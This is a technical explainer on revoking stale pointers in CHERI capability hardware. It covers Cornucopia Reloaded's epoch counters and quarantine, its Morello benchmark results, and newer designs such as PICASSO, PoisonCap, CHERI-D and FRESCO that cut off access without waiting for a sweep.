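### How long freed memory has to wait

If a program frees memory during a sweep, the allocator has to wait for another sweep, because the current one may already have passed a page that contains a pointer to the freed object.

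The kernel maintains a public epoch counter so that allocators can work out when to reuse memory. It starts at zero and goes up by one just before each sweep and again after it. An even number means that no sweep is running, and an odd number means that one is. In this example, a program frees object A before a sweep and object B during it:

| Counter | Sweep | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|---|
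| 4 | None running | Freed | In use |
| 5 | First sweep running | In quarantine | Freed |
| 6 | First sweep finished | Can be reused | In quarantine |
| 7 | Second sweep running | – | In quarantine |
| 8 | Second sweep finished | – | Can be reused |

Before the memory is safe to reuse, the counter must advance at least twice if it was even when the allocator recorded it, or at least three times if it was odd. A CheriBSD tutorial, *Heap temporal memory safety*, simplifies the rule to an increase of two, but that would allow object B's memory to be reused at 7, when the second sweep has just begun.

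The allocator must set the bits in the bitmap before it reads the counter. Otherwise, it could read 4, and a sweep could begin and pass several pages before the new bits were visible to the kernel. The allocator would then reuse the memory when the counter reached 6, although a stale pointer might remain on one of those pages. Processors can reorder memory operations, so CheriBSD's *CHERI_REVOKE(2)* manual page includes an instruction that enforces the order.

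A sweep covers the whole process, so several allocators in one program can share it. If the counter has advanced far enough, an allocator doesn't have to request its own sweep. While a sweep runs, the allocator wrapper used in the experiments puts newly freed memory into a second quarantine. If that also fills up, the program has to wait.

### What a stale pointer can still do

Cornucopia and Reloaded guarantee that when a sweep ends, only the allocator still has capabilities to memory it marked before the sweep began. The allocator doesn't reuse that memory until then, so a program can't use an old pointer to access a new object, an error called use after reallocation.

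Use after free remains possible until revocation takes effect, because the program can still read and write the old object through a stale pointer. CheriBSD's tutorial demonstrates this with a short program that frees an object and then uses it without crashing. When the reader adds a line that forces a sweep before the access, the program fails.

Reloaded shortens this period. Once a sweep begins, the program can no longer load a usable pointer to anything marked before the sweep, even from pages the kernel hasn't reached. But pointers to objects freed during the sweep can keep working until the next sweep.

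Filardo and colleagues consider this gap an acceptable tradeoff for better performance. To exploit a stale pointer, an attacker usually needs the memory to be reused, either for a new object or for the allocator's records, and quarantined memory is used for neither. For the same reason, the allocator can't keep its quarantine list inside the freed memory, where a program might still change it.

This argument is convincing for bugs in a program but less so for revoking a hostile party's access. The old contents may be what the owner wants to protect, and the delay has no fixed limit because the wrapper checks the size of the quarantine only when the program asks for memory. In the 2024 tests, two of the eight benchmark programs never triggered a sweep. In the CheriBSD tutorial's desktop example, the graphics server's counter had reached 210, meaning 105 completed sweeps, while a smaller service's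 counter was still at zero.

A program can force a sweep and wait for it to finish. CTSRD-CHERI's *Revocation APIs* describes a function that returns only after the kernel has revoked all pointers to memory freed before the call. This guarantee doesn't cover memory freed during the call or afterward. *Revocation APIs* describes the function as mainly for testing and demonstrations, and warns that it can be very slow. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, avoids the delay by checking the bitmap whenever a program loads a capability.

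Revocation leaves the address in a capability intact, so a program that uses addresses to label its records could confuse a new object with an old one at the same address. Cornucopia also doesn't protect objects on the stack, where functions keep their temporary data. In 2020, Filardo and colleagues focused on the heap because attackers exploit heap errors much more often, and noted that a compiler can move an object to the heap if a pointer to it might outlive the function.

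### Software and standards in 2026

CheriBSD has included a form of Reloaded since version 23.11. Version 24.05 added kernel worker threads, which let a program start a sweep, do other work and complete the revocation later (CheriBSD, 2024). The current version, 26.07, came out on 24 July 2026 and is based on a development version of FreeBSD from May 2025 (CheriBSD, 2026).

The manual for 26.07 describes two system calls for revocation. One gives an allocator access to the epoch counters and to its part of the bitmap. The other runs a sweep, either while the caller waits or in the background. If a background sweep fails, the kernel retries when the allocator next checks on the sweep.

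A hostile component with write access to the bitmap could set bits to disable other components' pointers, or clear bits to keep its own stale pointers working. The kernel therefore requires an allocator to present a capability for the memory whose bits it will change, with the special permission that ordinary pointers lack. The wrapper in the published experiments bypassed this check for convenience, so the experiments did not test protection against such attacks.

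Developers are also working to bring these features into the main version of FreeBSD. The wrapper has to look up some information about each freed object twice. CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD* says the project will replace the wrapper with revocation built into the allocator, which its developers expect to be faster.

Morello is a prototype, so wider use of this method depends on other processors. For 64-bit processors, the draft CHERI RISC-V standard has an optional extension called Svyrg, which uses four bits in each page-table entry. These bits provide the load barrier and record which pages have received capabilities, so that the kernel can skip the others. 32-bit processors can use other methods, such as CHERIoT's.

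In April 2026, Kurd and Mazzinghi reported that CheriBSD and the QEMU emulator still worked with version 0.9.3 of the standard, although patches were available to demonstrate the latest form of Svyrg. Codasip, a processor company, was still porting Reloaded to Linux on RISC-V.

The standard is also behind schedule. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* set a target of 2025 for ratification, but the draft was still at version 0.9.9 in July 2026. The next update, *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707*, made only minor changes to the material planned for version 1.0. Hardware designs are already available. In March, lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026) announced one of them, an open-source 64-bit system that can run Linux. Such a system's processor would also need the load barrier to run Reloaded.

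## What do CHERI's memory sweeps cost?

In the 2024 tests of Cornucopia Reloaded, revocation slowed the worst-affected program by 29.4 percent and reduced a busy server's throughput by 12.8 percent. The slowdown depends mainly on how much memory a program frees, so revocation slows even programs that never keep a stale pointer. In seL4, by contrast, most of the work happens when somebody calls revoke. *PICASSO* (2026), a proposal for different hardware, calls sweeping "the most contested aspect of CHERI".

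### The tests on Morello

Filardo and colleagues ran all three sweeping designs on Morello boards, which have four 2.5 GHz cores. The original Cornucopia had run on a much slower experimental processor, so they largely rewrote it for Morello. They made their version of CHERIvoke by removing the part of Cornucopia that runs alongside the program. The figures for Cornucopia and CHERIvoke therefore come from these new versions.

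Every program in the tests, including the baseline programs, was a CHERI program with bounds on its pointers. The baseline also used the same memory allocator, Microsoft's snmalloc, but without the wrapper that manages the quarantine. The percentages therefore measure the overhead that revocation adds to CHERI and exclude any overhead of CHERI itself compared with an ordinary processor.

Eight of the programs came from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of long calculations. To represent servers, the researchers used pgbench, which sent 170,000 transactions to a PostgreSQL database, and a benchmark for gRPC, a system that lets programs call each other over a network. They ran each SPEC program twelve times under each design, restarting the board after every three measured runs.

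In the SPEC and pgbench tests, the application and the background sweep each had their own core, and everything else ran on the other two. This arrangement is favorable because a fully loaded machine has no spare core for sweeping. The gRPC server used two cores, and the sweep competed with it for processor time.

Sweeps started when freed memory reached the usual threshold of a quarter of the heap, or a third of the memory still in use, with a stated minimum of 8 megabytes.

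### Run time, traffic and memory

Cornucopia Reloaded's two largest slowdowns were 29.4 percent for xalancbmk, which transforms XML documents, and 23.1 percent for omnetpp, a network simulator. Cornucopia slowed the same programs by 29.7 and 24.8 percent, so Reloaded made little difference to their total run time.

A poor choice of allocator can slow a program as much as sweeping does. Filardo and colleagues cite earlier measurements of newer versions of the same two programs. With the standard Linux allocator instead of snmalloc, xalancbmk ran at about half speed and omnetpp ran 20 percent slower.

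Sweeping also uses memory bandwidth. Reloaded increased memory traffic by 60 percent for xalancbmk and 45 percent for omnetpp, compared with 68 and 50 percent for Cornucopia. Across the SPEC programs, Reloaded added a median of 87 percent as much traffic as Cornucopia. In pgbench, it added less than half as much as Cornucopia but still increased traffic by 96 percent over the baseline. The cores share this bandwidth, so sweeping could also slow other programs on a busy machine.

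The elapsed time in pgbench doesn't reflect all of the sweeps' overhead. Without sweeps, the database server used its core for only 290 of the test's 598 seconds, which left plenty of idle time for sweeping. The gRPC server had less idle time, and its throughput fell by 12.8 percent with Reloaded and by almost exactly the same amount with Cornucopia.

With a quarter of the heap in quarantine, peak memory should rise by about 33 percent. It rose more than that for omnetpp, xalancbmk and libquantum, mostly because these programs kept freeing memory while the system was still processing the previous batch. In pgbench, the quarantine averaged 5.6 megabytes, less than 4 percent of the memory the server process was using.

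### Pauses and slow requests

Reloaded's main advantage is that it stops programs for much less time. The table also gives the times within which 99 percent and 99.9 percent of requests finished (the 99th and 99.9th percentiles).

| | CHERIvoke | Cornucopia | Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pause, pgbench | 20 ms | 6.2 ms | tens of µs |
| 99th percentile minus median, pgbench | 27 ms | just under 10 ms | 5.4 ms |
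| Mean pause, gRPC | – | 8.7 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Increase at 99th percentile, gRPC | – | 37 ms | 15 ms |
| 99.9th percentile compared with baseline, gRPC | – | 9.9 times | 9.6 times |

CHERIvoke could not be tested with gRPC because of a bug. Reloaded's median pause with gRPC was 323 microseconds, longer than in single-threaded programs, probably because the kernel had to stop threads on two busy cores.

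In pgbench, the load barrier's later interruptions totaled a median of 860 microseconds per sweep. In gRPC, they averaged 6 milliseconds and ranged from 0.3 to 39 milliseconds. In programs that follow many pointers, such as omnetpp and xalancbmk, they could add up to more than Cornucopia's single pause, but they were spread over the whole sweep.

In gRPC, Reloaded's 99.9th-percentile latency was hardly better than Cornucopia's, and some requests waited through two complete sweeps. Filardo and colleagues suspect that the background thread used its full share of processor time whenever it ran, and that the wrapper blocked the server when the second quarantine filled up. Lowering the thread's priority might help with the first problem. In pgbench, where the sweep had its own core, 99.9th-percentile latency was essentially the same as without revocation. But pgbench sends each transaction only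 after the previous one finishes, so a long pause delays just one transaction, while on a real server it could delay many requests.

A few pauses were far longer than usual. In pgbench, eight of Reloaded's roughly 40,000 or more pauses lasted more than ten milliseconds, while 92 of Cornucopia's lasted more than a second. The researchers suspect that the kernel had trouble stopping threads in the middle of system calls. One Reloaded pause in gobmk, a program that plays Go, also took just over ten milliseconds, perhaps because the processor switched to another task. An early sweep in every libquantum run paused the program for about half a millisecond.

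These are measurements, so unlike seL4's timing analyses, they don't guarantee a maximum pause. Filardo and colleagues warn that the longest delays could be a problem even for systems with fairly loose deadlines.

Revocation can take much longer than the pause it causes. In gRPC, the background part of a sweep took 86 milliseconds on average. A program that forced a sweep just to revoke one pointer would have to wait for the whole sweep.

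### How many sweeps a program needs

The quarantine policy gives a simple rule for the number of sweeps. If each one starts when the quarantine reaches a quarter of the heap, then:

sweeps ≈ memory freed ÷ (mean heap size ÷ 4)

For example, omnetpp had a mean heap of 365 megabytes and freed 73.8 gigabytes, or about 75,570 megabytes. Dividing the amount freed by a quarter of the heap, 91.25 megabytes, gives 828 sweeps. The researchers counted 827. The table applies the rule to all the programs for which they published these figures.

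| Program and input | Mean heap (MB) | Freed (GB) | Sweeps predicted | Sweeps measured | Sweeps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xalancbmk | 625 | 66.9 | 438 | 426 | 0.57 |
| astar, lakes | 235 | 3.36 | 59 | 39 | 0.15 |
| omnetpp | 365 | 73.8 | 828 | 827 | 0.88 |
| hmmer, nph3 | 49.3 | 2.06 | 171 | 168 | 1.45 |
| hmmer, retro | 20.4 | 0.579 | 116 | 117 | 0.48 |
| gobmk, trevord | 124 | 0.212 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
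| pgbench | 23.0 | 55.1 | 9,813 | 10,072 | 14.8 |
| gRPC | 340 | 4.65 | 56 | 54 | 1.54 |

The match is close partly because Filardo and colleagues recorded the heap size and the amount of memory in quarantine at each sweep. It therefore mostly confirms that sweeps started at the intended threshold. To predict the number of sweeps for a new program, you would have to estimate how much memory it will free and how large its heap will be.

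The rule fails for astar, a pathfinding program. Over 39 sweeps, it freed 88 megabytes per sweep, or about 38 percent of the heap instead of 25. Changes in heap size can't explain the difference, because the average heap size already includes them. The program probably frees memory in large bursts. The wrapper checks the threshold only when the program asks for memory, and it can't start a sweep while another is running, so a burst can take the quarantine well past a quarter of the heap.

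The pgbench figures work out to 5.6 megabytes per sweep, although the stated minimum was 8. With that minimum, there would have been about 7,050 sweeps instead of 10,072. One hmmer input also averaged only about 5 megabytes per sweep, so the minimum apparently didn't apply to these runs as described.

The rule also gives an estimate of the total work. Heap size cancels out when you multiply it by the number of sweeps, so each gigabyte freed leads to at most four gigabytes of heap to scan. The kernel scans less if it can skip pages without capabilities. Under the rule, pgbench could need 24 times as many sweeps as xalancbmk after freeing slightly less memory because its heap was much smaller, but each sweep also had less memory to cover.

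But a sweep covers the whole process, and the pgbench server used at least 140 megabytes in total, about six times its heap. Sweeps ran nearly fifteen times a second, and each one also had to scan any pages outside the heap that contained capabilities. That may be part of why memory traffic almost doubled.

### Trading memory for fewer sweeps

A larger quarantine means fewer sweeps but more memory waiting for reuse. The following estimates for omnetpp assume that it frees the same total and always has 274 megabytes in use, three quarters of its mean heap. The last column assumes that every page of the heap contains capabilities.

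| Quarantine as share of heap | Memory in quarantine | Sweeps | Heap scanned in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 MB | about 2,480 | 738 GB |
| 25% | 91 MB | 828 | 295 GB |
| 50% | 274 MB | 276 | 148 GB |

Raising the quarantine limit from 25 to 50 percent of the total heap triples the memory in quarantine and reduces the number of sweeps by two thirds. It only halves the scanning, because each sweep covers a larger heap.

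A larger quarantine also keeps stale pointers usable for longer. With a quarantine of a quarter of the heap, omnetpp started a sweep about every 1.1 seconds, but with half the heap the interval would be more than three seconds. An owner who wants to cut off a hostile component would therefore prefer more frequent sweeps, despite the extra work.

Filardo and colleagues did not tune the threshold, and they say a quarter may not be the best choice. They also suggest returning the physical memory behind fully quarantined pages to the operating system. The wrapper could then leave those pages out of its count and sweep less often, though the addresses could not be reused until a sweep had finished.

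### What the quarantine costs by itself

To separate the overhead of sweeping from that of the quarantine, Filardo and colleagues also ran programs with the quarantine and bitmap but no sweeps. In pgbench, Reloaded was only modestly slower than this version up to about the 98th percentile. For most transactions, then, the delay came from managing the quarantine, and sweeping mattered mainly for the slowest few. They conclude that improving the quarantine might help interactive programs more than making the load barrier faster.

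The time added by sweeping is harder to isolate in the SPEC results. Filardo and colleagues suspect that snmalloc behaves differently when a second thread returns the freed memory, so subtracting one run time from another doesn't measure the effect of sweeping alone.

Quarantine slows programs down because it stops allocators from reusing memory soon after a program frees it, as they normally do. *CHERI-D* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) explains that a thread can usually take a recently freed block from its own small store without waiting for other threads. If the block is in quarantine, the allocator has to use slower structures that threads share. The program also spreads over more memory, so the processor's caches hold less of what the program needs. *PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) reports more cache misses and memory traffic when reuse was delayed.

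The choice of allocator therefore affects the results. snmalloc depends less on immediately reusing freed memory than jemalloc, CheriBSD's default allocator, so the default setup may be slower than the 2024 figures suggest. CheriBSD's *MRS* manual page, which describes the wrapper, calls revocation experimental and says its effects on performance are "not fully characterized". All threads share one lock-protected quarantine queue, which the manual page warns will be a significant bottleneck when many threads allocate memory at once.

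A secure system should also erase freed memory, so that a stale pointer can't read the old contents and the next owner can't find capabilities left there. *PoisonCap* treats Cornucopia with erasing as the proper baseline for security, and reports that erasing substantially increases omnetpp's run time.

### From Morello to other processors

Morello is a first-generation prototype based on Arm's Neoverse N1 processor. Filardo and colleagues used a kernel that was not fully compiled for CHERI, partly to keep Morello's quirks from slowing the sweep. They regard their results as the most realistic upper bounds so far for desktop and server machines. That is reasonable for the workloads they tested, but the bounds may not hold for other programs or later processors.

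The number of sweeps depends on the program, its allocator and the quarantine policy, so a faster chip would not by itself reduce it. The time each sweep takes depends on the hardware, especially memory bandwidth, caches and spare cores. If a new processor runs programs much faster but reads memory only slightly faster, sweeping could take a larger share of the running time.

*PoisonCap* provides a partial check, having run Reloaded on CHERI-Toooba, a two-core experimental processor at 25 MHz. Of the SPEC programs tested, omnetpp had the highest overhead, whereas on Morello it came second to xalancbmk. It needed more than 2,000 sweeps, compared with 827 on Morello, although it ran a shorter input with about half as many allocations. A smaller heap would explain the extra sweeps, since the quarantine would reach its threshold sooner, but the allocator was also different.

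None of the Morello programs with published heap figures had an average heap larger than 625 megabytes. On a server with a 64-gigabyte heap, the amount of memory scanned per gigabyte freed should stay about the same, but each sweep would cover roughly a hundred times as much memory as in xalancbmk. Sweeps would be less frequent and take much longer, and a stale pointer could remain usable until the next one.

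## Can capability hardware cut off access without waiting for a sweep?

Capability hardware can cut off access without waiting for a sweep if the processor checks something besides the capability. On an ordinary CHERI processor, the capability alone determines whether an access goes ahead, so a stale pointer works until a sweep finds it. Newer designs also check a bit in a table, a number next to the object or a marker in the freed memory, so old pointers stop working almost as soon as the program calls free. All these designs still sweep memory, but only to make something reusable later.

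The oldest of these designs, CHERIoT, is for small devices. The designs for larger machines date from 2026 and so far run only in emulators and on FPGAs, which are chips that researchers can reconfigure to test a processor design.

### CHERIoT's load filter

A CHERIoT pointer has a 32-bit address, 32 bits of metadata and a validity tag. CHERIoT keeps a revocation bitmap much like CheriBSD's, with one bit for every 8 bytes of heap. CheriBSD's kernel reads its bitmap only during a sweep, but a CHERIoT processor reads the bitmap whenever a program loads a heap capability from memory. Norton (2023), in *CHERIoT*, calls this check a load filter. A CHERIoT (2023) poster sets out the steps:

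1. The processor loads a value the size of a pointer. If the validity tag is clear, the value is ordinary data and goes straight into the register.
2. If the tag is set, the processor works out the capability's lower bound. A capability that points outside the heap needs no further check.
3. For a heap capability, the processor reads the revocation bit for the lower bound.
4. If that bit is set, the processor clears the tag before the value reaches the register.

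Suppose a program frees a 64-byte object and leaves three pointers to it in memory. The allocator sets eight bits. From then on, loading any of those pointers gives the program a value it can't use, and the allocator doesn't need to know where they are.

The filter checks a pointer when the program loads it from memory, not when the program uses it. A pointer already in a register can therefore still work after the memory it points to is freed, until the program stores the pointer and loads it back. This exception is small on a single-core device, because only the thread that called free has its pointers in the registers at that moment. Every other thread's saved registers are in memory, so they go through the filter when the thread resumes.

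CHERIoT still needs a quarantine. If the allocator cleared the eight bits and reused the memory while an old pointer remained, the filter would let that pointer through to the new object. So the allocator holds the freed memory until after a sweep, which a small hardware engine can run in the background. According to the CHERI Alliance, software can start this engine and restrict its range, but can use it only to clear the tags of capabilities to freed objects. OpenTitan's *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification*, from an open-source project for security chips, describes an engine that doesn't change any capability the processor writes during the sweep. This is safe because the program can't load a stale capability and write it somewhere else.

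The extra lookup is practical when memory is small. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* specifies a 3 KiB bitmap for 192 KiB of main memory, and the bitmap fits on the chip. Small memories also take little time to sweep. An engine that checks one 8-byte capability per clock cycle needs 65,536 cycles to sweep 512 KiB, or about 3 milliseconds at 20 MHz.

A server with a 64-gigabyte heap would need half a gigabyte of bitmap, even at CheriBSD's one bit per 16 bytes. Most of the bitmap would be in main memory, so loading a pointer could often require a second slow memory access. *PoisonCap* calls CHERIoT's table "eminently practical" for on-chip memory but far more challenging on larger machines.

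### Why a 4-bit color runs out

Memory coloring assigns the same small number, called a color, to a pointer and to the memory it points to. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which works on processors without capabilities, gives each 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit color and stores the pointer's color in otherwise unused address bits. The processor compares the two colors at each access. When a program frees an object, the allocator recolors the memory, and the old pointers no longer match. EROS's allocation counts worked on the same principle, with 48 bits instead of 4.

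Four bits give 16 colors. If a program reuses the same piece of memory a thousand times a second, the colors start to repeat after 16 milliseconds, and an old pointer may then match a new object. Nothing stops a program from changing an ordinary pointer's color or pointing it at another object of the same color. Coloring alone therefore catches many errors but can't be relied on to catch them all.

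Microsoft proposed combining colors with CHERI, which can protect the color inside a capability, but nobody has built this combination. The allocator would reuse a piece of memory until its colors ran out, then quarantine it until a sweep had removed the old capabilities. This would make the guarantee exact but still require sweeps. With about 15 uses per sweep, the 2,792 sweeps that omnetpp needed in one set of tests would fall to roughly 190.

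Storing a four-bit color for every 16 bytes adds 3.1 percent to memory use, and an eight-bit color would double that overhead. Larger objects also take longer to recolor, since a one-megabyte object has 65,536 colors to change.

### PICASSO gives each allocation an identifier

*PICASSO*, which researchers at Ericsson and four universities published in February 2026, colors capabilities but not memory. Each color is a 21-bit identifier for one allocation, stored in the capability, which allows 2,097,152 identifiers per process. Most of the bits come from a field that CHERI uses for sealing, a way to make a capability temporarily unusable.

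A table holds one bit for each identifier, which comes to 256 KiB per process however large the heap is. Suppose a program asks for 64 bytes:

1. The allocator picks an unused identifier, say 700, marks bit 700 as valid and writes 700 into the new capability.
2. The program copies the capability and narrows some of the copies. All of them contain 700, because changing the identifier takes a permission that only the allocator has.
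3. Each time the program reads or writes through one of them, the processor checks bit 700. If the bit is invalid, the access fails.
4. When the program calls free, the allocator marks bit 700 as invalid. If it was invalid already, the program has freed the object twice, and the allocator catches that as well.

All the old pointers stop working at the same time, and the allocator can immediately give the memory to a new object under a different identifier. The old pointers keep their validity tags, so *PICASSO* calls this "retracting" the pointers and uses "revoking" only for the later step of clearing the tags.

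PICASSO checks a validity bit at every heap access. CHERI's designers had rejected a protected table because they expected the lookups to be slow. PICASSO reduces the delay by keeping the address in the capability, whereas EROS had to consult its object table to find the object. The processor can therefore fetch the data and the validity bit at the same time, and finish the load once it has both. A store has to wait for the check, since a write to a new object would be hard to undo. A small buffer close to the processor's memory unit holds the bits for up to 8,192 objects, so most accesses don't need to read the table. Capabilities for memory outside the heap skip the check.

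### The sweep that recycles identifiers

The allocator can't assign identifier 700 to a new object while old pointers still contain it. By default, it requests a sweep from the kernel when less than 1 percent of the identifiers remain unused. The kernel copies the validity table, and a background thread clears the tag of each capability whose identifier was invalid in the copy. Those identifiers then return to the pool. Any that become invalid during the sweep return after the next one.

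This sweep uses Cornucopia Reloaded's method, but it isn't urgent because the pointers it looks for have already stopped working. It can even search the pointers that the kernel holds while the program runs, whereas Reloaded has to stop the program to do that.

The number of sweeps depends on how many objects a program allocates, not on how much memory it frees. In the tests, omnetpp made 129.6 million allocations and triggered 76 sweeps, about one per 1.7 million allocations. That rate is consistent with each sweep recovering roughly 80 percent of identifiers on average. The database SQLite made only 224,917 allocations, so it never ran out of identifiers and needed no sweeps, while Cornucopia swept 272 times in the same test.

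### What the PICASSO tests found

The prototype extends CHERI-Toooba and runs with a single core on an FPGA at 25 MHz. In the comparison, "Cornucopia" refers to the version of Reloaded in CheriBSD 25.03.

| | PICASSO | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC programs, average slowdown | 5% | 11% |
| omnetpp, slowdown | 38% | 268% |
| SPEC programs, average extra memory | 8% | 34% |
| SQLite, average slowdown | 8% | 11% |
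| SQLite, slowdown in the worst phase | 12% | 62% |
| PostgreSQL, lost throughput | 6.2% | 23.1% |
| gRPC, lost throughput | 3% | 15.6% |
| gRPC, 99th-percentile latency | 5% longer | 3.7 times as long |

Running on a single core puts Cornucopia at a disadvantage, because the program has to stop whenever the sweep runs. With a second core, Cornucopia's average slowdown on SPEC fell to 8 percent and its slowdown on omnetpp to 90 percent. PICASSO on one core was still faster than Cornucopia on two, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

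In an eight-hour gRPC run with more than 8 million allocations, PICASSO swept four times, with no visible effect even on the slowest requests. This is stronger evidence than the averages because Reloaded's long delays on Morello occurred when requests had to wait for sweeps.

The researchers also ran the Juliet tests, a collection by the US standards institute NIST of small programs with known errors. PICASSO caught the error in all 1,385 faulty programs and reported none in the corrected versions. Cornucopia in its normal setting caught the double frees but none of the uses after free, as its weaker guarantee would suggest. It caught every error when the researchers made it sweep at every free, but they considered it too slow to be practical that way.

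PICASSO limits how many objects can be live at once. In *CHERI-D*, Wang and colleagues report that PICASSO couldn't run omnetpp on a larger input, which had about 2.17 million objects in use at its peak. *PICASSO* says that extra objects could fall back on Cornucopia's protection, but the prototype apparently didn't do so in that test.

Processors with several cores pose a more serious problem because each core has its own buffer of recently used validity bits. If one core frees an object, another may keep using the old bit, and a stale pointer there would still work. In the PICASSO prototype, every core would have to clear its buffer before a free was certain to take effect everywhere. The researchers left a faster solution for later.

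### PoisonCap marks the freed memory itself

In PoisonCap, which followed in May 2026, the allocator fills an object's memory with "poison capabilities" when a program frees the object. These special tagged values block access to the memory where they are stored. The processor detects them when it fetches that memory, so it can refuse the access without checking a table.

Each poison capability records the bounds of the freed object. Wang and colleagues use these bounds to make protection "hierarchical", so it also works for allocators inside other allocators. Many programs have such an inner allocator, which obtains a large block from malloc and divides it up. Cornucopia has one bitmap and one special permission, so it protects only the layer that uses them, normally malloc.

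Suppose malloc gives SQLite a block from address 8,192 to 12,288, and SQLite's own allocator gives part of the program 64 bytes, from 8,256 to 8,320:

1. The program returns the 64 bytes to SQLite's allocator, which fills them with four poison capabilities. Each records the bounds 8,256 to 8,320.
2. The program tries to use its old pointer. The pointer's bounds are no wider than the recorded ones, so the processor refuses.
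3. SQLite's allocator can still use the same memory, because its own capability covers the whole block.
4. When SQLite returns the block to malloc, malloc fills it with poison that records the bounds 8,192 to 12,288. SQLite's capability now fails too, while malloc's wider one works.

So each distributor can revoke what it passed on, as Redell wanted, but only if it passed on less memory than it has. If two parties hold capabilities with the same bounds, the poison affects both.

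PoisonCap blocks access to memory as soon as it is freed, but doesn't allow the memory to be reused immediately. It keeps Cornucopia's quarantine and sweeps, so it doesn't make sweeps much rarer. It can also detect when a program reads newly allocated memory before writing to it, although CheriBSD's existing software isn't yet fully compatible with that option.

The PoisonCap prototype ran on a two-core CHERI-Toooba processor at 25 MHz and added 1.1 percent to the processor's logic. On the SPEC programs, it was slightly faster than a version of Cornucopia Reloaded that erases freed memory, and it caused 1.49 percent less memory traffic on average. Reloaded does less work when it doesn't erase memory, so PoisonCap would probably slow down a system that doesn't erase memory now.

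PoisonCap caught all the uses after free in the Juliet tests. MSET, a newer collection, generated twelve such tests, and eight could run. Four tried to access memory between free and reuse, and the poison stopped them. The other four tried to access it after reuse, when a sweep had already disabled the pointers.

The sweep itself could use the poison instead of the bitmap, and the researchers demonstrated this with SQLite. But their prototype assumes that the system never swaps memory to disk, and the SPEC tests still used the bitmap.

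A write to poisoned memory fails without raising an error. If the program reads the same address immediately afterward, the processor may return the value it was about to store, before canceling the write. The freed memory remains unchanged, but the faulty write can go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues say a finished design should deal with this.

### CHERI-D puts a number beside each object

CHERI-D, from June 2026, is the closest of these designs to the allocation counts of KeyKOS. It stores an 8-bit number next to each object, just outside the bounds of the program's capability, so the program can't change it. The capability contains a copy of the number and the location of the original. The processor compares the copy with the original at each access.

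When a program frees an object, the allocator raises the object's number by one. Old capabilities fail from then on, and the allocator can reuse the memory immediately. After 254 uses the numbers run out, and that piece of memory goes into quarantine until a sweep has cleared the old capabilities. This sweep allows CHERI-D to use numbers of only 8 bits.

For objects under 64 bytes, the number is usually in the same cache line, the block of memory a processor fetches at once, so checking it takes no extra fetch. Larger objects, up to 4 KiB, use a small table at the top of their memory page. Anything bigger has no number and depends on Cornucopia's ordinary sweeps.

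Reusing memory is much faster with CHERI-D than with a quarantine. Allocating and freeing a 2 KiB object takes 186 clock cycles without protection, 403 with CHERI-D and 1,746 with Cornucopia, which has to set a bit for every 16 bytes. On a single-core CHERI-Toooba, Wang and colleagues measured average slowdowns on the SPEC programs of 1.6 percent for CHERI-D, 5.8 percent for PICASSO and 13.3 percent for Cornucopia Reloaded. The number of sweeps in omnetpp fell from 2,792 to 12. CHERI-D also passed 2,422 Juliet tests for uses after free and double frees.

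The size limit matters a lot for some programs. In SQLite, objects above 4 KiB accounted for 99.5 percent of heap memory, so CHERI-D reduced the number of sweeps only from 267 to 242 and the average slowdown from 7 to 6 percent. In gRPC, 99th-percentile latency with CHERI-D was still 190 percent higher than without protection, compared with 279 percent for Cornucopia. PICASSO has no size limit and avoided sweeps in both cases.

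### A second number when the first runs out

In the draft paper *CHERI-D Reincarnate*, Wang, Woodruff and Moore (2026) propose a way to remove most of the remaining quarantine. An object's memory is still usable when its number runs out, so the allocator gives that memory another number, stored next to the exhausted one, and continues to reuse it. A later sweep makes the exhausted number available again. Memory goes into quarantine only if all its numbers run out before a sweep can recover one.

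Reincarnate also covers objects of up to 1 gigabyte. When the program frees a larger object, the allocator has the operating system remove that object's memory from the program's address space.

Reincarnate also handles objects shared between cores. In one test, two cores use the same object, and each keeps the object's number in its private buffer. The first core changes the number, as it would when freeing the object, while the second tries its old pointer. On the PICASSO and CHERI-D hardware, the second core may still find the old number in its buffer and allow the access. Reincarnate discards such entries when the processor's caches signal a change, and it consistently caught the stale pointer.

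The draft tests two ways to find the entries to discard. A small map identifies them exactly, while a filter needs less hardware but sometimes empties the whole buffer unnecessarily. The draft's headline figure, a 1.7 percent average slowdown on SPEC, is for a version with neither. The slowdown was 2.5 percent with the map and 3.2 percent with the filter. Both are still low, and they are the relevant figures for a processor that has to cut off access on every core.

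On SQLite the slowdown was between 0.7 and 1.2 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for Cornucopia Reloaded, and the number of sweeps fell from 267 to one. A financial program called swaptions needed 9,516 sweeps with Cornucopia, 7,384 with CHERI-D and 7 with Reincarnate. The FPGA had room for only two cores, so nobody has tested the design with more.

### FRESCO extends the check to local variables

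The designs above protect the heap. A function keeps its local variables in a stack frame, an area of memory that other functions reuse after it returns. A pointer to one of these variables can survive the return and give access to whatever is stored there next. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) extends PICASSO to cover this case. Each function call gets an identifier, which all pointers to its local variables inherit, and the function marks the identifier as invalid when it returns.

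Programs call functions far more often than they allocate objects, so two million identifiers would soon run out. In FRESCO, the compiler works out which functions might let a pointer to their variables escape, and only those functions get identifiers. In omnetpp, that was 111 of about 2,200 functions. FRESCO also divides memory into segments, each with its own validity table and its own two million identifiers. The same identifier can refer to different things in different segments, so the processor uses the address to find the right table.

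With both measures, omnetpp used 2 stack segments instead of 3,470. FRESCO could also run the larger omnetpp input that had exceeded PICASSO's limit. The researchers used a proof checker to prove the core of the compiler's analysis, assuming the compiler gives it complete information about where pointers can go. They did not verify the code that collects this information.

FRESCO slowed the SPEC programs by about 4 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for PICASSO and 11 percent for Cornucopia, although it protects more than either. Better bookkeeping explains much of the lower slowdown. Replacing only PICASSO's method of tracking free identifiers reduced omnetpp's slowdown from 38 to 15 percent.

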